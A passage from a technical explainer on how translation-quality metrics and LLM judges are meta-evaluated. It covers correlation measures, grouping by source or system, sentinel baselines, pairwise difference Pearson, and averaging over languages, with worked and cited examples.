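| Spearman's correlation | 0.258 [0.145, 0.367] | 0.303 [0.194, 0.405] |
| MAE | 27.71 [25.67, 29.89] | 18.64 [16.96, 20.45] |
| Signed bias | +23.04 [+20.30, +25.72] | +9.54 [+7.04, +12.00] |

Qwen is ahead on every measure, but the evidence for its lead varies. The two judges' intervals for MAE and bias are far apart, so Qwen's scores are clearly closer to the human ratings. Their intervals for both correlations overlap heavily, and a standard test that allows for the correlation between the judges gives a p-value of about 0.22 for the difference in r. The study therefore doesn't establish that Qwen follows differences in quality better than LLaMA.

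Much of LLaMA's extra error comes from scores that are too high. Its average score is 13.5 points higher than Qwen's, while its MAE is 9.1 points higher. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores might therefore close most of the gap in MAE without changing either correlation.

The measures do disagree within some groups of answers:

| Group | Answers | r, LLaMA | r, Qwen | MAE, LLaMA | MAE, Qwen |
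|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 60 | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.64 | 16.39 |
| Writing | 60 | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.64 | 21.71 |
| High temperature | 100 | 0.264 | 0.184 | 24.33 | 14.74 |

"High temperature" refers to answers that GPT-2 generated with more randomness. In all three groups, LLaMA has the higher r, but Qwen has the lower error. The study gives no confidence intervals for these groups, but with 60 answers the 95% interval for a weak correlation extends about 0.25 in each direction. LLaMA's lead of 0.024 on writing is therefore negligible, and its lead of 0.08 on the high-temperature answers could easily be due to chance.

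The gap of 0.31 on instruction following is less likely to be due to chance. If the two judges correlate with each other as strongly there as they do overall, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That estimate is too low, because instruction following is one of five categories and the 60 answers respond to only 20 questions. Still, LLaMA may be better at judging which answers follow instructions, even though its scores are too high.

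### The same order with a different gap

Correlation can also hide a disagreement about how much better one set of outputs is than another. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studies decompilers, which turn compiled software back into readable code, and language models that tidy up the result. One person and an LLM judge rated 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs. But the judge's ratings showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the person's did, almost entirely because the two scored the raw code differently.

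One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to show which of them was right. When the rater scored four of the pairs again, only a quarter of the ratings were identical. The larger gap is unlikely to be random noise, though, because it appeared in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four qualities rated. A developer deciding whether the tidying step is worth adding would need to know how large the improvement is, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

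### Small errors and serious errors

The results from WMT's 2024 competition show the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale. Dilanni and Deutsch ranked 26 metrics on English–German by Pearson's r and by tie-aware pairwise accuracy (acc_eq), calculating both within each source segment. COMET-22 ranked fourth by r but 11th by acc_eq, while MetaMetrics-QE, which doesn't use a reference, ranked 19th by r but ninth by acc_eq. They give no intervals for these ranks, but the data cover more than 700 segments and over 20 translation systems, so chance alone probably doesn't explain such large differences in rank.

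An experiment with artificial metrics suggests one reason. Dilanni and Deutsch used the human MQM annotations to build a metric for each category of error, such as mistranslation or punctuation. Each metric detected its own category perfectly and missed everything else. They then compared acc_eq with their proposed measure, the Pearson correlation of score differences.

Across the categories, an artificial metric's acc_eq had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors in its category and 0.30 with their average severity. For the measure based on Pearson, the figures were 0.40 and 0.74. Acc_eq, which counts pairs, therefore favours metrics that detect frequent small errors, while the Pearson-based measure, which takes the size of gaps into account, favours metrics that detect serious ones. Both abilities are useful, so a tester has to decide which one matters for the task.

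### Reversals that may be chance

Nagarkar and colleagues found that BLEU had a much higher error than BERTScore on the quality of reasoning, but also a higher tau (0.086 against 0.001). The higher error mostly reflects the min-max mapping, and the difference in tau may well be due to chance. They give no confidence intervals, but five models answered 50 questions each, and with 250 answers the standard error of a tau near zero is about 0.04. BLEU's higher tau is therefore no reason to prefer it.

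Even a single measure can rank metrics differently on different samples of the same data. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested this with 32 metrics on 30 datasets from translation, summarisation and other tasks. They repeatedly split each dataset's inputs into random halves, ranked the metrics on each half with the same measure, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. With all outputs pooled, the two rankings' tau averaged 0.774 for Pearson's r and 0.753 for tau-b.

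A tau of 0.774 means that about 11% of the pairs of metrics changed order between the two halves. Many of the 32 metrics were variants of one another, so they could easily change order, and rankings based on a full dataset would be more stable. Even so, if one metric has the higher r and another has the higher tau-b, a tester should first check whether each advantage holds on both halves of the data.

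Pearson's slightly higher consistency doesn't make it the more accurate measure. If a dataset contains many broken outputs, both halves will contain some, and the metrics that detect them will get a higher r in both halves.

Gao and colleagues also compared the metric rankings produced by 12 combinations of a correlation (Pearson, Spearman or tau-b) and one of four ways of grouping the outputs. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically. The rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when only the correlation did.

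## Which outputs should be compared with each other?

Grouping can change the ranking of metrics because it determines which outputs an agreement measure compares.

### Three groupings

Suppose N systems each translate M source segments. Let xᵢⱼ be the metric's score for system i's translation of source j, yᵢⱼ the human rating of that translation, and c any agreement measure. A dot in place of an index means "all", so x•ⱼ stands for the metric's scores for all translations of source j.

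| Grouping | Formula | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | c(x••, y••) | Can one cutoff separate good translations from bad ones, whatever the source? |
| Per-source | (1/M) Σⱼ c(x•ⱼ, y•ⱼ) | Which of several translations of this text is best? |
| Per-system | (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ•, yᵢ•) | Which of this system's translations most need a human editor? |

The invented table in the first section, with three systems and three segments, gives these results:

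| Measure | Pooled | Per-source | Per-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| tau-b | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| MAE | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The per-system correlations are high because the metric puts each system's translations in almost the right order. The per-source correlations are low because it reverses the human order on segment 2, where both r and tau-b are −1. MAE stays the same because it averages the errors of individual outputs without comparing them. Grouping would change it only if some groups were larger than others.

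Very few pairs of outputs in a real test set share a source. For WMT's 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues count about 169 million pairs when all 18,000 translations are pooled. About 12 million come from the same system and only 120,000 from the same source, so roughly 93% share neither. Human ties are also rarer in the pooled data, at 34% of pairs compared with 53% within sources. As a result, a metric that produces no ties can reach a tau-b of at most about 0.81 on the pooled data and 0.69 within sources. Part of any gap between pooled and per-source tau-b therefore comes from this difference in human ties rather than from the metric.

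WMT's early rankings of translations allowed only per-source comparisons, but ratings on an absolute scale made all three groupings possible. In 2021 the organisers pooled the outputs, arguing that the other groupings gave only a partial view. They used all three groupings in 2022, and in 2023 they combined pooled Pearson correlations with per-source acc_eq.

### Why hard sources raise pooled correlations

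In the next example, three systems translate an easy source and a hard one.

| Source | Human ratings | Metric's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 90, 85 | 79, 80, 81 |
| Hard | 60, 55, 50 | 39, 40, 41 |

The metric reverses the human order for both sources, so its per-source r is −1. But its pooled r is 0.96, because it scores translations of the easy source about 40 points higher than those of the hard one. Its per-system r is 1, because each system has one translation of each source and the metric always scores the translation of the easy source higher. Pooled tau-b is only 0.20 here because six of the 15 pairs share a source. With thousands of sources, such pairs would hardly affect tau-b.

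Pooled r is the sum of two parts. If every source has the same number of translations,

r = r_B · √(bₓb_y) + r_W · √(wₓw_y)

Here r_B is the correlation between the sources' average scores and their average ratings, and r_W is the correlation between the outputs' deviations from those averages. The proportions of variance between sources are bₓ for the scores and b_y for the ratings, and the corresponding proportions within sources are wₓ and w_y. When most of the variance lies between sources, r_W has little influence on the overall correlation, even though it is the part that matters for choosing a translation.

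### Sentinel metrics

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much a metric could gain from this. They built sentinel metrics, from which they deliberately withheld information needed to judge a translation. One uses only the source and another only the reference, so neither has access to the translation it scores. A third uses only the translation (the "candidate"), so it may detect bad grammar but can't check the meaning.

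Each sentinel converts its text into a vector with XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained multilingual language model, and then converts the vector into a score with a small neural network. Perrella and colleagues trained the sentinels to minimise the squared error against human ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2022 competitions, first on direct assessments and then on MQM. They added the sentinels to the 2023 competition. The table gives Pearson's r for Chinese–English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics share a rank if the difference between them is not statistically significant.

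| Metric | Pooled | Per-source | Per-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) | 0.610 (1) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) | 0.578 (2) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0 (14) | 0.561 (3) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0 (14) | 0.525 (4) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) | 0.378 (9) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) | 0.345 (12) |
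| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) | 0.020 (22) |

Only four real metrics, all large models trained on human ratings, ranked above the source-only sentinel under pooled r. Kendall's tau showed the same pattern. The sentinel's pooled tau was 0.397, slightly higher than CometKiwi's 0.391, but its per-source tau was zero.

The sentinel's pooled r also indicates how much the difficulty of the source matters to the human ratings. The sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score, so it can account only for differences between sources. Its r of 0.54 means that at least 29% of the variance in the ratings lies between sources.

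Pooling can also lower a metric's correlation. The pooled r of chrF is close to zero, although chrF is moderately good at comparing translations of the same source. Overlap with a reference probably depends partly on how many acceptable translations a source has, which varies between sources and adds noise when outputs are pooled.

Grouping may also explain why PrismSrc, a metric that works without a reference, had a moderate correlation at the segment level but a negative one at the system level in the 2023 competition. For English–German, its pooled r was 0.425 and its per-source r only 0.102. Its scores mostly reflected differences between sources, which don't help to rank systems that all translate the same sources.

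Perrella and colleagues suspect that trained metrics learn some of the same shortcuts as the sentinels. For example, texts with many names may be harder to translate, so a metric that penalises every name would have a positive pooled correlation even if all the names were translated correctly. Grouping by source largely removes this advantage, because all translations of a text should contain the same names.

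Their evidence is suggestive. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650). Some correlation with the sentinel is expected even from a good metric, since hard sources get worse translations, and the human ratings themselves correlated with it at 0.540. The two programs' similar designs and training data may also have contributed. But XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, even though humans had rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect, which looks like a real bias against long texts.

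Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by source before calculating segment-level correlations. WMT's official 2023 ranking used per-source comparisons for half of its segment-level tasks, yet the sentinel metric that scores the candidate translation alone would still have ranked tenth, just ahead of COMET and BLEURT-20.

Perrella and colleagues also made two sentinels to check tie calibration, the step in acc_eq that treats small differences in score as ties. They added tiny random amounts to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which both use few distinct values. This adds no information, but it raised acc_eq considerably when human ties were rare, because calibration could remove almost all of the altered metrics' ties but not those of the original metrics. They therefore advise against choosing the threshold for ties on the test data, though they found that choosing it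 on separate data can also be unfair if human ties are more or less common there.

### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Per-source r gives every source equal weight, including those whose translations are nearly equal in quality. In the first section's invented table, segment 2 lowers the average to 0.31, although its human ratings span only 10 points and the metric's scores only 4. Dilanni and Deutsch designed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to exclude comparisons between translations of different sources without weighting every source equally.

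PDP builds on the previous section's formula for r, which uses differences between outputs rather than their scores. Dilanni and Deutsch's proof lists every difference in both directions, so that the differences average zero. The differences have twice the variance of the original scores, and the covariance between the metric's and the humans' differences is also twice the original, so the factors of two cancel and r is unchanged.

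Pooled r is therefore a correlation over differences between all pairs of outputs, including pairs from different sources. PDP keeps only the pairs that share a source:

PDP = Σ(xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)(yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ) / √( Σ(xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ)² · Σ(yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ)² )

Each sum runs over every source j and every pair of systems i and k. If all sources have the same number of translations, PDP equals r_W in the earlier formula.

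PDP for the invented table is 0.90. Segment 2 subtracts 60 from the numerator, while segments 1 and 3 add 1,110 and 1,125. PDP also includes sources whose translations all have the same human rating, which per-source r drops because their correlation is undefined. The human differences for such a source are zero, but any differences in the metric's scores still enlarge the denominator and so lower a positive PDP.

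The next table shows some of the 26 metrics in WMT's 2024 English–German data, including Perrella and colleagues' sentinels. Ranks are in brackets.

| Metric | Pooled r | Per-source r | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.443 (1) |
| MetaMetrics-QE | 0.357 (5) | 0.221 (19) | 0.321 (8) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.332 (8) | 0.372 (6) | 0.281 (13) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.223 (16) |
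| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0 (25) | 0 (25) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.246 (15) | 0 (25) | 0 (25) |
| BERTScore | 0.201 (18) | 0.229 (18) | 0.241 (15) |

The source-only and reference-only sentinels rank above BERTScore under pooled r, although only BERTScore uses the translations. Both sentinels score zero under the other two measures.

MetaMetrics-QE ranks 19th under per-source r but fifth under pooled r. Recognising hard sources does not seem to be the main reason, because the metric also ranks eighth under PDP, which excludes comparisons between sources. Its low per-source rank seems to come mainly from sources whose translations differ little, which the per-source average weights the same as all others.

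Dilanni and Deutsch argue that a good agreement measure should rank the candidate-only sentinel low, since it can't check the meaning. It ranks 16th under PDP and 6th under acc_eq. For Japanese–Chinese it falls from 12th under acc_eq to 21st under PDP, but for English–Spanish it rises from 10th to 7th. They consider the Spanish result less reliable because many translations had perfect human scores. The metrics' acc_eq values for English–Spanish all lie between 0.680 and 0.689, so small differences could easily change the ranks.

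### Four kinds of noise

Dilanni and Deutsch ran four tests in which they added noise to a copy of the English–German human ratings, including the outlier test described in the section on Pearson's correlation. They expressed the loss of agreement as a share of the loss from replacing the copy with randomly drawn ratings. A loss of 0 means the noise had no effect, and a loss of 1 means agreement fell as far as with random ratings.

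| Noise added to the copy | Less affected | More affected |
|---|---|---|
| Random amount for each output | Pooled r, PDP | Per-source r, acc_eq |
| One extreme score | Per-source r, acc_eq | Pooled r, PDP |
| Same amount for all outputs of one system | Pooled r, PDP | Per-source r, acc_eq |
| Random amount for each source | Per-source r, acc_eq, PDP | Pooled r |

The last row confirms that PDP is unaffected by how hard a source is, because a shift shared by the scores of all translations of a source cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

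The first row is a weaker argument for PDP than it may seem. Robustness to noise is useful if the noise is in the human ratings. Noise in the metric's scores is a real fault that the test should detect, so a measure that hardly changes in response is less useful. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it compares two versions of the same ratings.

### Frequent errors and heavy errors

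The results for four of Dilanni and Deutsch's artificial metrics, described in the previous section, show how acc_eq favours frequent errors and PDP heavy ones. Ranks among 23 error categories are in brackets:

| Category | Errors | Average weight | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 0.646 (1) | 0.600 (1) |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 (3) | 0.038 (15) |
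| Omission | 187 | 4.10 | 0.450 (10) | 0.320 (3) |
| Failed translation | 39 | 25 | 0.431 (16) | 0.459 (2) |

Together, the punctuation errors account for 262 penalty points, while the failed translations account for 975. Acc_eq ranks the punctuation detector far higher because a comma can make one of two otherwise equal translations better. PDP's ranking is closer to what most readers would care about.

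However, the last row also shows a weakness of PDP. A metric that recognised the 39 failed translations and gave every other output the same score would get 0.459, more than XCOMET's 0.443 on the same data, but it would be useless for choosing between two ordinary translations. The sensitivity to outliers seen in the noise test therefore also occurs with real ratings. Limiting extreme scores would help, but the tester would then have to decide how severely to score a failed translation.

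### Comparing the same two systems

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* adds a fourth grouping, by pairs of systems. For each pair, it computes the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores on every source. It then correlates the two lists of differences, squares the correlation and averages the squares over all pairs.

The squared correlation shows roughly what share of human ratings a metric can save. Suppose a tester has human ratings for some sources and metric scores for many more, and combines them to estimate how much better one system is than the other. The metric scores reduce the variance of that estimate by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation. If the squared correlation averages 0.40, the tester therefore needs about 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* calls this average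 the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

Like PDP, this ratio uses only differences within a source. However, correlating the differences for one pair of systems removes the average gap between the two systems, which PDP keeps. Squaring also removes the sign, so a metric that always preferred the worse translation could get a high ratio. Ignoring the sign is reasonable here because the human ratings correct the metric's errors, but someone using such a metric to choose translations would always get the worse one.

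### Choosing the best of several answers

The difference between pooled and within-source agreement also affects LLM judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge choosing the best of four answers to the same prompt. The data contained 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

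The main result is the share of the possible gain that the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random answers) / (quality of best answers − quality of random answers)

All three are averages over prompts. Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for always choosing the best answer. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that gives them all the same score gets an average reference score of about 0.74, the same as random choice.

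GPT-5's r was 0.47 when pooled but only 0.27 within prompts. Its recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the earlier formula, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 to the pooled r of 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

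Ties were another cause of the low recovery. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, so it isn't a general solution.

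Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Pooled r is higher than within-prompt r for every judge, so it can make a weak judge look adequate. But these results don't show that it leads to choosing the wrong judge, because it puts the judges in exactly the same order as recovery, while within-prompt r swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini.

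Two further results support this. Calibrating the judges with non-decreasing mappings raised pooled r by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. In a pilot with 24 prompts and answers from a single model, pooled r was 0.70 and recovery only 2.2%. The pilot is too small for a reliable estimate, but it matches a common use in which a developer draws several answers from one model and keeps the best.

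The choice of candidates also affects the scores. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, pooled r rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Grouping by prompt doesn't remove this effect, so the test should use candidates that are as similar to each other as those the judge will have to choose between.

### When pooled agreement is the right test

A filter with a fixed cutoff does compare translations of different sources, so pooled agreement is relevant to it. In the example with an easy and a hard source, a publisher who wanted only translations rated 70 or more could set the metric's cutoff at 60 and make no mistakes, even though the metric ranks the worst translation of each source highest. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that per-source correlations don't test whether a metric measures quality in absolute terms, and think meta-evaluation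 should test this too.

Pooling makes sense only if the human ratings mean the same thing for every source. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), annotators picked the best and worst of three translations of each sentence. The best translation of a hard sentence therefore has the same rank as the best translation of an easy one, even if it's much worse, and differences in a metric's scores between sentences only add noise when the outputs are pooled. For translation from Esperanto into Spanish, COMET's average tau within sentences was 0.422, but the size of its pooled tau was only 0.177. For MetricX, the figures were 0.415 and 0.200. Each direction had only one annotator, but pooling reduced the size of tau for all four metrics in both directions.

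Even with absolute ratings, a high pooled correlation may reflect little more than the difficulty of the sources. A tester can check this by reporting a baseline, much like the constant baseline for MAE, from a source-only sentinel, a program that scores segments without access to the translations. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, COMET's pooled r was 0.396, well below the sentinel's 0.540. COMET could still improve a filter, because its per-source r of 0.364 shows that it detects differences in translation quality that the sentinel can't.

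Per-source correlations rely on small groups and also separate metrics less clearly than pooled correlations. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, Perrella and colleagues found 24 distinct ranks with pooled r and only 14 with per-source r. Across their 30 datasets, Gao and colleagues likewise found that pooled correlations distinguished between metrics best and ranked them most consistently, followed by per-source and then per-system correlations.

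As with Pearson's r in the previous section, this consistency doesn't make pooling more accurate, since a metric that recognises hard sources will benefit in every large sample. PDP is a reasonable compromise for choosing among translations because it combines all the sources in one calculation without comparing them with each other. The tester should still check how much the result depends on a few failed translations.

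## What does averaging over languages change?

WMT tests metrics on many language pairs and ranks the metrics by their average result. The top-ranked metric can change with the type of average and the choice of languages.

### Macro-average, size-weighted average and pooling

Suppose a test covers L languages, with nₗ outputs in language l, and an agreement measure has the value cₗ in that language.

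| Method | Calculation | What has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | Σ cₗ / L | Each language |
| Size-weighted average | Σ nₗcₗ / Σ nₗ | Each output |
| Pooling | One calculation over all outputs | Each output, and comparisons between languages count too |

The last two methods give the same mean absolute error (MAE), because both add up all the errors and divide by the number of outputs. They can give very different values for Pearson's r and tau-b. Some writers call the second method "micro-averaging" and others use that name for the third, so readers can't tell from the name alone which method the tester used.

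In the next example, a metric reverses the human order in both of two languages.

| Language | Human ratings | Metric's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 80, 90 | 90, 80, 70 |
| 2 | 20, 30, 40 | 40, 30, 20 |

| Measure | Each language | Macro-average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | −1 | −1 | 0.81 |
| tau-b | −1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| MAE | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Pooled r is high because the metric and the humans both score language 1 about 50 points above language 2, the same effect as with easy and hard sources in the previous section. Pooled tau-b is positive because nine of the 15 pairs compare translations in different languages, and the metric orders all nine correctly. The share of such pairs grows with the number of languages. If there were 16 languages with equal numbers of translations and no overlap in ratings, a metric that ordered the languages correctly but reversed the order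 of the translations within each one would have a pooled tau of about 0.88.

Pooling can also make a good metric look worse. Suppose humans rate three translations 70, 80 and 90 in each of two languages, and the metric scores them 70, 80 and 90 in one language but 50, 60 and 70 in the other. Its r is 1 in each language, but pooled r is 0.63 because the metric's scores are 20 points lower in the second.

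Real metrics have offsets of this kind. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built artificial translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that metrics score some languages differently from others. As a result, translation systems' average metric scores over languages were inconsistent with human judgment. According to Lavie and colleagues, a likely cause is that trained metrics tend to reproduce the quality differences between languages in their training data. They may therefore give low scores to any translation into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training.

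*XQ-MEval* proposes a normalisation that aligns the metric's score distributions across languages. Its controlled translations help because simply standardising the scores within each language would also remove real differences in quality. To measure only how well a metric works within each language, evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating the agreement measure separately for each one, as IWSLT does with tau-b.

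### One language can decide a macro-average

A macro-average avoids comparisons between languages, but one unusual language can outweigh several others. Here are the correlations of two invented metrics in four languages:

| Metric | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 | Macro-average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

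D is better in three languages and has the higher median, but E has the higher macro-average. If language 4 had a third as many outputs as each of the others, D's size-weighted average would be 0.55, higher than E's.

Some testers average correlations with Fisher's z, which transforms each r before averaging:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The tester averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. For D, the z values are 0.693 three times and 0.100 once. Their average is 0.545, which converts back to r = 0.497. E stays at 0.500, so it still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.025 to 0.003.

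Fisher's transformation of r to z makes it easier to combine correlations from samples of different sizes. For normally distributed scores, the sampling error of r depends on r itself, while the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the correlation.

Fisher's z also gives more influence to very high correlations, because it stretches the scale near 1. A metric with correlations of 0.95 and 0.05 has a plain average of 0.50 but a Fisher average of 0.74, so it ranks below a metric with 0.55 in both languages under the plain average and above it under Fisher's. Fisher's z also fails if any correlation is exactly 1 or −1, since z is then infinite. This rarely happens with a whole language but often does with groups of three or four translations. Fisher designed the formula for Pearson's r, so a tester shouldn't apply it unchanged to tau-b or to a proportion such as acc_eq.

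### IndicMT Eval: Marathi decides the winner

A dataset from 2022 shows the same problem with real metrics. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *IndicMT Eval*, had language experts mark the errors in English sentences translated into five Indian languages. There were 200 sentences and seven translation systems, so each language had 1,400 ratings. Sai and colleagues then calculated Pearson's r and Kendall's tau for each metric in each language. These are the Pearson correlations for the five strongest metrics:

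| Metric | Gujarati | Hindi | Marathi | Malayalam | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-MQM | 0.465 | 0.529 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.557 |
| COMET-DA | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.426 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.525 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 0.387 | 0.590 | 0.577 | 0.438 | 0.571 | 0.513 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 0.417 | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.386 | 0.531 | 0.484 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.509 | 0.296 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 0.491 | 0.440 |

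The four COMET versions differ in the human ratings used to train them and in whether they need a reference ("QE" versions don't). Sai and colleagues conclude that COMET-MQM is the best metric overall. But it leads only in Marathi and Tamil, and COMET-DA beats it in the other three languages. Without Marathi, COMET-DA would have the higher average, 0.550 compared with 0.525. With Kendall's tau, COMET-MQM is also ahead over all five languages (0.403 to 0.386) and behind without Marathi (0.389 to 0.406).

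Fisher's z makes little difference here, raising COMET-MQM's average to 0.562 and COMET-DA's to 0.527. It also doesn't determine whether Marathi should count as much as the other languages. Two annotators agreed slightly less on Marathi than on any other language, with a Kendall's tau of 0.52 compared with 0.61 for Malayalam, but that is no reason to drop it. COMET-MQM may be better at Marathi. For scoring Gujarati, the Gujarati column is more useful than the average, and COMET-DA leads there by 0.092.

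Publishing the separate results also lets readers check the average. The paper prints 0.414 as the average for COMET-QE-DA, but the five values average 0.484, as in the table above. The correction moves COMET-QE-DA from below BLEURT-20 to above it.

### When equal weights and size weights disagree

Researchers face the same choice of weights when they use a metric to compare translation systems. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) scored systems from 0 to 100 with TransRubric, the team's own LLM-based metric. It averaged four sets of test data with equal weight, although the largest covers 1,056 translation directions and the smallest covers ten. The last two rows of the table compare that average with one that gives each direction equal weight.

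| Test data | Directions | Hy-MT3-7B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, 33 languages | 1,056 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| FLORES-200, low-resource languages | 256 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| WMT 2026 | 20 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Mandarin and minority languages | 10 | 82.8 | 70.7 |
| Average, each dataset equal | | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| Average, each direction equal | | 90.2 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek's model leads on three of the four datasets but loses on the team's average because of the ten directions between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. It wins if every direction gets equal weight. (It was also one of TransRubric's two judges, which may have helped its scores.) The team's average is reasonable for someone who cares about minority languages in China, while weighting every direction equally gives the expected score for a direction picked at random. Neither average is likely to match what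 a particular user translates.

### Why results from different languages aren't comparable

Averaging treats a correlation of 0.50 in one language as equivalent to 0.50 in another. Several differences between the datasets make this doubtful.

One thing that can differ between languages is the spread of translation quality. A metric gets a lower Pearson's r where the human ratings vary less, even if it is equally accurate (see the section on Pearson's correlation).

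With MAE, languages whose ratings vary widely can dominate the average, because larger errors are possible there. In this example, one language has widely spread ratings and the other has ratings that are close together:

| | Wide language | Narrow language |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 10, 50, 90 | 80, 85, 90 |
| Metric F | 30, 50, 70 | 80, 85, 90 |
| Metric G | 10, 50, 90 | 90, 85, 80 |

F puts every translation in the right order in both languages, but its scores in the wide language are too close together. G scores the wide language perfectly but reverses the order of the translations in the narrow one. F's errors of 13.3 in the wide language and 0 in the narrow one average 6.7, while G's errors of 0 and 6.7 average 3.3. Averaging therefore ranks G above F, even though G orders the translations in one language backwards.

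The tester can correct for this by dividing each error by that of the constant baseline, which always predicts the language's median rating. The baseline's error is 26.7 in the wide language and 3.3 in the narrow one. F's average then becomes 0.25 and G's becomes 1.0, so F ranks above G. But in a language where nearly all ratings are the same, the baseline's error is close to zero, and dividing by it makes even small errors very large.

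Languages can also differ in sample size. If metric D's correlation of 0.10 in language 4 came from only 30 outputs, its 95% interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.44. At the upper end, D's macro-average would be 0.56 rather than 0.475, well above E's. The macro-average gives such an uncertain correlation the same weight as one based on thousands of outputs.

The reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that isn't error, also varies between languages. If the errors are random, the observed correlation is roughly the correlation with error-free ratings multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A metric whose correlation with error-free ratings is 0.60 would get 0.57 in a language with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.42 in one with a reliability of 0.5.

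A metric's segment-level score can depend on which set of human ratings it is compared with. In WMT's 2025 competition, two annotators rated every ESA translation. For Czech–German, chrF scored 0.556 against the first set of ratings and 0.501 against the second. For English–Serbian, it scored 0.589 and 0.638. The number of ratings can also vary within one dataset. In WMT's 2026 data, Kanojia and colleagues found more than one rating for 19.2% of the combinations of segment and system. They averaged these ratings, and the averages contain less random error than the single ratings used for the other combinations.

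Metrics' averages are comparable only if they cover the same languages. Lavie and colleagues left three metrics out of their summary because they had scores for only three of the 16 language pairs. Results differ so much between languages that the choice of pairs could greatly raise or lower such a metric's average. For example, chrF's result was 0.730 for English–Icelandic but 0.465 for English–Korean.

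### WMT 2025: chrF ahead of Claude 4

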